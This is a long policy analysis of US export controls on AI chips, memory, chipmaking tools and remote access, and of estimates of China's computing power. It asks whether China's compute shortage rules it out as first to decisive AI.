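# Does China's shortage of computing power under US export controls rule it out as first to decisive AI?

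## What would it mean for China to be first to decisive AI?

American and Chinese companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These systems run on specialised chips. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the best ones, and Nvidia relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make its chips. Since October 2022 the US government has barred the sale of the most powerful chips to China. The US and its allies also restrict China's access to the machines it would need to make its own. Chinese firms have far less computing power than American firms. In late 2026, Rodriguez estimated in *China's AI runs on American chips* that the American total was roughly 16 times the Chinese total.

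Some people in the AI industry and in Washington believe that AI will soon be powerful enough to give the first country that gets it lasting dominance over all others. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, has recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. In an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz traces much of the belief's current popularity to two 2024 essays, one of them by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. If the belief is right, it matters a great deal whether a shortage of chips can keep China from getting there first.

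### What compute is for

Compute means the computing power used for AI. An AI model is a very long list of numbers, the model weights, which determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers train a model by starting with random weights, feeding it vast quantities of text and other data, and adjusting the weights slightly after each small batch in the direction that would have improved the output. The trained weights are stored in a file that a thief can copy, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that anyone has reached at the time.

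More training compute has meant better models. A model with more weights can capture more of the patterns in its data, and more data gives it more patterns to capture, but both increase the arithmetic needed for training. Performance improves predictably as developers increase model size and data together, a relationship known as scaling laws. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, attributes most of the historical gains in AI to the use of more compute. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the compute used to train a frontier model has risen about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 25,000 chips to train, and a single frontier model might take millions by 2030, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas's paper for the Center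 for Strategic and International Studies.

Training is no longer one giant run, though. Developers first train a model to predict text (pre-training), then put it through further rounds in which it practises particular tasks and learns from the results (post-training). The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, estimates that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024. It projects that this share will reach 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share falls from 67% to 7%. The number of chips in the largest pre-training run is therefore a much weaker indicator of who is ahead than it was three years ago.

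Running a finished model, which is called inference, also takes compute. Every copy at work occupies chips, so the stock of chips limits how many copies can work at once. At a compute ratio of 16 to 1, if the United States and China had the same model and gave the same share of their compute to running it, sixteen American copies would be at work for each Chinese one. That would matter a good deal if the copies were doing the work of weapons engineers or hackers. Free access to a model does not remove the limit. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI let anyone download the weights of its Kimi K3, but the model is too large for an ordinary computer, and almost all the chips that can host it come from American firms, as Froman and McGuire (2026) point out in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

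The remaining use of compute is experiments. Researchers find better training methods by trying many and keeping the few that work, and each trial uses compute. A better method then gets more out of every chip. Anthropic considers this feedback loop very important, and expects it to tighten as AI models take over more of the research. Qian says the shortage of compute leaves researchers at Chinese companies less free to test new ideas, which is one reason those companies struggle to recruit Chinese scientists from American laboratories.

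A chip shortage limits the total computing power for all of these uses, but a country can protect one at the expense of the others. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains good Chinese models under tight controls this way, arguing that it is much harder to deprive a single training run of chips than a whole industry.

### Decisive AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the standard term for dominance won through AI, "decisive strategic advantage", in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A project or state has this when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Decisive AI is AI capable enough to give its holder that advantage if the holder keeps its lead and uses it.

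This is a very high bar. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short encyclopaedia entry, notes that the power to destroy the world may fall well short of such an advantage, since a ruler might also have to be safe from attack. Mateusz adds that being much stronger than an opponent has often failed to bring control, as in the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. Iraq is the weakest example, since the invasion did topple the government. He also separates two claims that people tend to confuse: that an AI of this kind is possible in principle, and that a country could build one soon enough, under present conditions, to justify the effort. He doubts only the second.

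Whether an AI capability is decisive depends on how far its holder is ahead of everyone else. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that can find weaknesses in software and chain them into an attack without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese state could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. That would have been a serious advantage but far short of world domination, particularly if American companies had matched the model some months later.

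A lead of a few months becomes a large gap in capability only when progress is very fast. If capability, on some measure, doubles every year, a project six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every month, the same project is 64 times as capable. Bostrom's argument depends on progress being this fast. According to KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a guide to the relevant chapter, he observes that leading projects in the past have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next, and argues that a rival who starts only slightly later could still be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

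The same guide includes a dissent by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that new technologies usually spread and that a small group that gets ahead normally does better by selling its technology than by keeping it to itself. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. This estimate is for a small group, whereas a superpower starts with a large share of the world's resources and needs a correspondingly smaller jump.

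For China to be first to decisive AI, a developer under Chinese jurisdiction must reach it before anyone else, and the Chinese government must be able to command its use. The second condition matters because a company would most likely build the model, and a state gains no strategic advantage from a model it cannot direct. KatjaGrace observes that even an AI more capable than all of humanity would give nobody domination if its copies answered to many different owners. It is uncertain whether the Chinese government wants decisive AI. Mateusz looked at the evidence in early 2025 and found that the government was interested mainly in particular applications of AI, and found no clear statement that it sought domination.

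### The argument from compute

The case that the chip shortage settles the matter has three steps.

1. China has far less compute than the United States, and will go on having less through the years in which someone could build decisive AI.
2. Because it has less compute, China will get to decisive AI later.
3. Because it gets there later, China cannot dominate.

The first two, if true, mean that China will not be first, but the third is needed to show that China cannot come second and still win.

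Anthropic argues that a compute advantage compounds into better algorithms and then into a durable lead in AI. It has a commercial stake in this argument, because Chinese laboratories are its competitors and it accuses them of copying its models. McGuire also defends the argument, saying that the American edge rests on computing power alone because China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. Qian thinks China's strengths are usually overstated. She notes that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

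Some doubters expect China to make its own chips eventually. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025), a think tank, argues that the controls speed up China's drive for a self-sufficient chip industry, and CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* holds that they will not stop Chinese innovation over the longer term. If they are right, the American lead in computing power is temporary, and the outcome depends on whether decisive AI arrives before that lead ends.

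US policy can end the shortage sooner, so any forecast of Chinese compute depends partly on American politics. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute that year than its own factories could supply in any year before 2028 or 2029. Policy has since moved the other way as well. On 15 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access, the renting of chips in a data centre in another country, according to its export-control bureau (BIS 2026).

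China might also be better placed if decisive AI arrives early than if it arrives around 2030. Harithas argues in a CSIS paper that China needs enough chips in one place for one laboratory, whatever its national total. When the largest American clusters held about 100,000 chips, he thought China could match them with stockpiled, smuggled and home-made ones. He expects this approach to fail once competing takes millions of chips.

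Others accept the shortage but doubt that it will make China late. Harithas himself warns that Chinese researchers may find algorithms that need far less compute, though he concludes that scale wins in the long run. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that China has a clear path to being competitive unless American laboratories greatly improve their security. Stealing a model's weights would give China the model without the compute needed to train it.

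Present evidence suggests that a country's compute is only loosely linked to when it reaches a given level of AI. If the compute used in a frontier training run grows 4.2-fold a year, a country with a sixteenth of the compute is a little under two years behind. Yet Rodriguez puts the best Chinese models only about six and a half months behind the best American ones. The comparison is rough, since it sets a national total against the growth of single training runs, but that alone cannot explain so large a difference. Anthropic attributes the smaller gap to talent, evasion of the controls and distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that the cheap and capable models of the Chinese company DeepSeek made the controls more important than before. Whether he is right depends on how much of China's success would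 continue without American chips and American models to learn from.

The least secure claim is that whoever arrives later cannot dominate. It holds only if the leader stays ahead for long enough and uses the lead. Christiano's view that technologies spread directly challenges the first condition. Even Anthropic, which hopes for an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

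The usual precedent for whether a country would use decisive AI against a rival is the atomic bomb. The United States was the only country that had it from 1945 to 1949, and did not try to subdue the Soviet Union with it. Readers of KatjaGrace's guide disagreed about whether the United States could have done so. One thought the first bombs, followed by quick resupply, might have been enough. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its army and most of its industry. An American government with decisive AI could also hold back, and a Chinese project that arrived second would then still be in the contest. That alone would not make China dominant. If the American lead were too short to be decisive, both countries could easily end up with similar AI, without either being dominant.

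### What "rules it out" could mean

People who say that the shortage rules China out may mean that China cannot be first. Hardly anyone who has studied the export controls claims this. RAND, which supports the controls, writes that they impose costs but do not create absolute barriers. One credible path to victory would refute the claim, and stealing a finished model looks like one.

They may mean that it is unlikely. In that case the argument is weakened by having three steps that must all hold. If someone gives each step an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before, all three hold only about half the time. The other half includes worlds in which China dominates, but also those in which nobody does and those in which China lags and the United States never presses its advantage. So someone can doubt the argument and still think a Chinese victory improbable.

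Or they may mean that China cannot beat the United States to a better model through a larger training effort on its own chips, but could still win in other ways. China might steal the weights of an American model, or find a method so efficient that the old compute totals no longer matter. The United States might also stop for long enough to lose the lead its extra compute gives it. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay of September 2026 that Qian quotes, Amodei argued for slowing AI development, but warned that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

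## What do the US export controls restrict?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the US export controls and issues licences under them. A company needs a licence to send a controlled item to China, and for the most sensitive items BIS refuses by default. The controls cover finished AI chips, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feeds them data, the machines that make chips and, since November 2026, large-scale remote access.

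The official aims of the controls have broadened. The Bureau of Industry and Security said its rules of October 2022 and October 2023 were meant to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the rules of December 2024 aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry.

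### Chips, memory and machines

Whether a chip needs a licence depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The October 2023 rules set the main threshold at 4,800. They also limit performance density, which is TPP relative to the chip's area, to stop chipmakers getting round the threshold by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones. AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a law firm's guide for Chinese companies, lists the main chips over the threshold, including every leading Nvidia data-centre chip from the A100 to the B300.

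Manufacturers design chips to stay under the export thresholds. After the first rules, Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China, with links to other chips just slow enough to pass. BIS dropped the link-speed test in 2023, bringing both chips under the controls.

Taiwanese factories make most of the restricted chips, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. It also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive such goods. In October 2023 it added two Chinese designers of AI chips and their subsidiaries, so any foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) needed a licence to supply them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Because American designers dominate the market, controls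 on their products restrict most of the supply. *Beyond Chips*, a review of the controls by the think tank American Action Forum, cites figures showing that chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon made up 96% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another beside the processor. Without it, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the supply. The December 2024 rules added HBM to the export controls and extended the US Bureau of Industry and Security's authority over foreign-made goods, so a Korean company may need an American licence to sell its own memory to China.

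Of the US export controls, those on chipmaking machines depend most on allies. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print circuits onto silicon with light of such a short wavelength that they need far fewer steps than older machines to print the finest circuits. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines, and the Dutch government has not let it ship one to China. The five big suppliers of chipmaking tools, by American Action Forum's count, are ASML, Japan's Tokyo Electron and three American companies. Since 2022 the Netherlands and Japan have worked with the United States to restrict sales of critical tools. But US controls have usually been stricter than allied ones, and foreign companies have sometimes made sales that American companies could not.

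Chip controls reduce China's compute sooner than tool controls do. If BIS refuses a shipment of chips, China has less compute that same year. If a Chinese factory cannot buy a machine, it keeps using the ones it has, and the main effect is that it makes fewer chips years later. Memory controls probably fall in between, since Chinese chipmakers can draw on stockpiles until they run out. If somebody builds decisive AI within two or three years, controls on chips and remote access will matter most. If it takes a decade, tool controls will matter more. American Action Forum points out that the West's Cold War export controls delayed its adversaries' access to technology but did not block it permanently.

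### From October 2022 to the H200

The first rules, of 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips and the tools for making them. On 17 October 2023 BIS extended the rules to more chips and more countries. It also began to require a licence for chips going to any company headquartered in China, even for use in a data centre elsewhere. On 2 December 2024 it added controls on memory, tightened those on tools and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List.

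In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a much wider scheme that sorted countries into tiers and required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It also required licences for the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those whose weights are not published (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, after protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The November 2026 rule formally repealed it, including the control on weights.

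In December 2025, the Trump administration decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. The H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed and has more memory, so it is far above the thresholds. The administration changed the licensing policy and left the thresholds in place. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips up to the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The change did not extend to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

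Under the policy, sales of a product to China may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, and the seller must certify that Chinese orders will not take factory capacity from American customers. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study of the policy by the think tank Institute for Progress, estimated that BIS could approve up to a million chips, which would have given Chinese laboratories about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make itself that year.

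Beijing then held up the chips. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, but Nvidia made about 250,000 and in early March reportedly stopped production because the Chinese government had not approved the imports. In mid-March its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that China had now given approval and that production would restart. By late November shipments of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, had halted, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which did not give a cause. One analyst told the newspaper that a long halt could speed up the move to Chinese chips. Encouraging that move is a plausible motive for Beijing's earlier delay, although the government may have had others. Whatever its motive, for some weeks in early 2026 part of China's chip shortage was Beijing's own choice, which it could reverse.

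US approval has not been easy to get under case-by-case review either. ByteDance and Alibaba, two of China's largest technology companies, applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned all the applications without acting on them, according to a House disclosure of 19 November 2026 reported by the newsletter ChinaTalk.

### The November 2026 rule

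Until November 2026, a Chinese company could apparently rent the best Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, although it could not lawfully buy them for use there. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the regulations because the seller ships nothing to the user. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

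The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on remote access to advanced semiconductors on 15 November 2026, filed it for public inspection the next day and put it into force on 19 November. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as keeping American computing power from being used to train or run models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage or disinformation. Because of an executive order, official texts now use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

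The rule requires a licence to supply controlled chips to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. ChinaTalk puts this at roughly 760 H100s, a tiny cluster by frontier training standards. The rule adds together data centres that share work over a network, so operators cannot stay below the limit by splitting the work across sites. AnJie Broad finds the text unclear on whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all customers together. If it applies separately, one large data centre could still serve many Chinese companies with several hundred chips each.

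A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts. In AnJie Broad's reading, a Singapore company does not count just because it has Chinese founders, staff or minority shareholders. The rule still applies if a Chinese company rents computing through an intermediary. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, and must resolve any refusal to answer before they ship. The rule can also apply to chips already in place, because an operator needs a licence if its data centre later takes on Chinese customers and passes the limit.

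The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. BIS does not think these systems pose the same threat to national security. The exemption does not cover generative models, which produce text, images or other content, and a company that uses the exemption must file a report with BIS. But the same chips can do both kinds of work, so BIS would have to find out which they were doing. McGuire told ChinaTalk that a broad reading of the exemption would leave a very large loophole. ChinaTalk also found that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips there, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this.

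Chinese companies can also design their own AI chips and have a foreign foundry make them. Since January 2025, foundries have had to presume that any advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip. They could overcome this presumption without a licence in several ways, such as having an approved packaging company (which assembles the finished chip) attest to the chip's characteristics. The November rule removes two of these routes and narrows others for designers that are located in China or have a Chinese parent company, so BIS must generally approve or authorise the designer. TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to a *Financial Times* report that ChinaTalk cites. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that chip designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as "authorised" either.

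Sellers now also need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that the chips will end up in China. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the shipments every month.

The rule's weakest part may be its legal basis. BIS now maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since 2023, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. That is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice, or with its support for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over remote access. Operators who object to the rule can cite both. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments "significant but contestable".

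Enforcement is also uncertain. Data centres that were already renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence or face future export restrictions. BIS confirmed the deadline of 17 February 2027 in guidance on 1 December (Feng, *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*). AnJie Broad warns that operators must hold the licence by then, not just have applied for it. BIS will decide case by case and has not said what factors it will consider. ChinaTalk thinks the rule could set back the growth of Chinese compute by months, but doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it firmly. The department stated in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue it.

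### Bills before Congress

A later administration could undo any of these rules without Congress, as the Trump administration did with the diffusion rule. Four bills would write parts of the policy into law or extend it. When American Action Forum reviewed them earlier in 2026, all four had support from both parties. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed the Chip Security Act, which would require better tracking of advanced chips. The AI OVERWATCH Act would put limits on sales of the most powerful chips into law. The MATCH Act would close gaps in the controls on chipmaking tools and press allies to adopt similar controls.

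Any of these bills not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Republican Representative Michael McCaul expects both parties to support chip-control legislation in the next Congress. The November rule could change before then, because BIS is taking comments on it until 19 January. AnJie Broad's guide, dated 3 December, still describes it as in force in its original form. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, has said the administration will tighten the controls further if it confirms that some of the most advanced chips have reached China.

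## How much less computing power does China have?

Estimates of America's computing power range from about five to sixteen times China's. Analysts can count China's legal chip purchases fairly well because chip companies report their sales. Smuggled chips and rented computing power are harder to count, since smugglers don't report sales and data centres rarely disclose their customers. But much of the variation is because the estimates measure different things.

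### The H100-equivalent

To add up dozens of kinds of chip, most analysts convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a pair of articles from April 2026, counts Nvidia's older A100 as about 0.3, Huawei's Ascend 910C as 0.77 and Nvidia's Blackwell B200 as about 2.5.

Peak speed leaves out much of what makes a chip useful, including the speed and size of its memory, its links to other chips and its software. For example, the H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the rules of October 2023, counts as only 0.15 H100-equivalents, so the roughly 1.5 million that Chinese companies bought add up to 224,000. Yet ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 at running finished models, because its memory is so fast. A model generates a word or part of a word at a time,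 and for each one the chip must read the model's weights from memory, so memory speed often limits how fast the model runs. H100-equivalents therefore understate how much China's H20s add to its capacity for running finished models.

It probably undercounts the American side too. According to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that work through long tasks using software tools) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. Newer chips have better memory and faster links as well as more arithmetic capacity, and American companies own most of them. Huawei's chips may also fall short of their rated speed. ChinaTalk says how well the chips and their software perform in practice is an open question.

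### Owned, rented and smuggled chips

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) owned more than 70%, about fourteen times the Chinese share, and Google alone owned about a quarter of the total. The Chinese figure includes Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by customers in mainland China, but not smuggled chips or chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

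ChinaTalk tried to count all the computing power China could use, and estimated it at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is roughly a seventh of the world total of about 20 million, and nearly three times the share Epoch AI estimated for China. The two estimates are close for the chips that both include. ChinaTalk's legal imports (460,000) and Huawei chips (700,000) come to about 6% of the world total. The rest of its count is about 200,000 H100-equivalents from smaller Chinese chipmakers, 450,000 smuggled and just over a million rented abroad. Against this larger total, the five American companies' advantage shrinks to about five to one.

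ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* describes a proposal by John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, to cap China's total AI compute at 10% of America's. China would be under the cap if only owned chips counted, but at about twice the cap if rented and smuggled chips were included.

A second ChinaTalk author, working separately, also arrived at 2.8 million by estimating how much compute China's AI services need. He calculated that serving models takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running around the clock. He assumed that these chips are busy 55% of the time, which implies 431,000 installed, and added 128,000 for training. He then multiplied the total by five, on the assumption that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are at work at any moment. The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks because the result depends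 heavily on that last assumption. If 10% of the chips are at work, the answer is 5.6 million, and if 30% are, it is 1.9 million. The calculation also seems to allow for idle chips twice, in the 55% and again in the 20%. Dividing the sum of 237,000 and 128,000 directly by 20% gives about 1.8 million.

More recent totals are higher. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress put Chinese compute at 4.6 million H100-equivalents for the year and projected 8.8 million for 2027, as reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. In November ChinaTalk used a new model to estimate that rented compute in large clusters is about 1.2 million H100-equivalents and that remote access supplies about a fifth of the national total, which implies a total of around 6 million.

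The table breaks down each estimate by source. Epoch AI's column adds the median that its *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives for smuggled chips to the chips that Chinese companies acquired legally. The shares for the Institute for Progress come from the Hindustan Times. Dashes mark gaps in the breakdown.

| | Epoch AI, end of 2025 | ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Institute for Progress, 2026 | ChinaTalk, November 2026 |
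|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total (H100-equivalents) | about 2 million | 2.8 million | 4.6 million | about 6 million (implied) |
| Legal imports | about two-thirds, with domestic chips | 16% | just over half, with domestic chips | – |
| Domestic chips | included above | 32% | included above | – |
| Remote access | left out | 36% | nearly a quarter | about a fifth |
| Smuggled | about a third | 16% | about a fifth | – |

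All three estimates that include remote access put it at 1 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Its share of China's total appears to fall sharply during 2026 because the later estimates have larger totals. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, gives a higher share, roughly 30%, in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*.

Chips scattered across small sites can serve users but cannot easily train a frontier model together. ChinaTalk's November model therefore includes a separate total for clusters of more than 2,000 chips, which ChinaTalk considers usable for frontier training. This total is about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, a third of it from remote access. In April ChinaTalk had doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large training runs, because data takes time to travel between China and a foreign data centre. The later view is more plausible because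 the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another, so their distance from China makes little difference.

Chinese bodies measure computing power in a different unit, the exaflop, which is a billion billion operations a second. China had 2,592 exaflops of AI compute at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, according to an official quoted in 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). The Global Times reported that the research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur had projected almost the same level for 2026, 2,576.5 exaflops, but growth of only 87.9%. If these counts use 16-bit numbers, 2,592 exaflops equals about 2.6 million H100s, or about half that if they use 8-bit numbers. The 16-bit reading fits the American estimates reasonably well. The Institute for Progress total without remote access is 3.6 million,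 but that includes smuggled chips, which official statistics may miss.

The sixteen-to-one ratio that Rodriguez gives for total AI computing power is probably too high. ServerNews gives the same ratio, but for training compute. Epoch AI estimates that total compute worldwide grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022, and 2.6-fold in the most recent year. If the world's 20 million H100-equivalents grew at one of those rates during 2026 and the five American companies kept their 70% share, those companies would end the year with 36 to 46 million, eight to ten times the Institute for Progress figure for China. A tenfold gap is a reasonable working number for late 2026.

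### China against single American laboratories

Comparing national totals makes China look better placed than any of its laboratories is. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates have wide ranges, such as 1 to 2.5 million for Google DeepMind. But OpenAI alone probably had about 60% as much compute as ChinaTalk found in all of China a few months later, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind together probably had more than that Chinese total.

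China's computing power also runs the recommendation systems of its shopping and video apps, surveillance, and AI services for businesses, and at least five large companies and a number of start-ups split what remains for frontier AI. ChinaTalk puts the whole country's training compute at 128,000 H100-equivalents, about a seventh of what OpenAI would have had for research and training if it split its compute evenly between that work and serving users, as it roughly did over 2025. The Chinese estimate is rough because ChinaTalk scaled it up from a single training run that DeepSeek disclosed. Spending also differs widely. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two of the best-known Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

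Chinese clusters are smaller too. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 by early 2028. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about fourteen times Horinger's current capacity. The Chinese state could try to pool chips from many sites and companies, but any single company has far less computing power than the national total.

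### From a ratio to a delay

Compute lag measures the gap in time. Suppose the leader has *R* times as much compute as the follower, and the leader's compute multiplies by *g* every year. The leader had the follower's present amount *t* years ago, where *g* to the power *t* equals *R*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

compute lag in years = log(*R*) ÷ log(*g*)

With a tenfold gap and fivefold yearly growth, this is 1 ÷ 0.699, or 1.43 years, which is about 17 months.

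The result depends heavily on the growth rate. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. At fourfold growth a tenfold gap is a lag of 20 months, and at sixfold growth 15. Total compute has grown more slowly, so the same gap in total compute is a longer lag. In months:

| Yearly growth | Fivefold gap | Tenfold gap | Sixteenfold gap |
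|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold (all AI chips, latest year) | 20 | 29 | 35 |
| 3.3-fold (all AI chips, average since 2022) | 16 | 23 | 28 |
| 5-fold (frontier training runs) | 12 | 17 | 21 |

The ratio and the growth rate should describe the same thing. If the tenfold gap is between national totals, the growth rate of national totals applies, and the lag is about two years. If the gap is between the largest training runs on each side, the lag is about 17 months. At fivefold annual growth, doubling the gap adds only about five months, so the uncertainty over whether America has five or sixteen times as much compute changes the lag by about nine months.

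The formula assumes that China is on the same growth curve as the United States, at an earlier point. This hardly affects estimates of how long ago the United States had China's present compute, which use only past US growth, but it matters a great deal for estimating how long China will take to reach the present US level. The Institute for Progress projects that Chinese compute will grow 1.9-fold in 2027. At that rate, China would need about three and a half years to reach ten times its present compute, and US compute would also have grown by then.

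According to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), the Institute for Progress itself found a shorter lag: a sixteenfold advantage in training compute would put American models about 13 months ahead if Chinese laboratories did not use distillation. The formula gives 13 months only if *g* is about 13, far above any estimate of growth in compute alone, so the think tank probably also counted improvements in algorithms. Its 13 months would then be a capability lag, which can be much shorter than a compute lag.

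### Is the gap widening?

Chinese executives say the shortage is getting worse. On 18 November 2026, a few days after BIS issued the remote-access rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that reduced access to advanced computing could delay a future generation of the company's Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he said, according to The Straits Times. A day later, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. Wu has also said that Alibaba's shortage could become more severe over the next two years, the Hindustan Times reported. Both companies have stockpiles and profitable businesses, while start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have smaller reserves and less income, and need to keep releasing new models to raise money.

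The executives' statements are more credible because they could hurt their companies' share prices, though executives may also find it convenient to blame Washington for delays that have other causes. High prices are also evidence of scarcity. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Part of the difference pays smugglers for their risk. The same article put the supply of Chinese-designed AI chips in 2026 at up to 3.5 million, against demand for well over 5 million.

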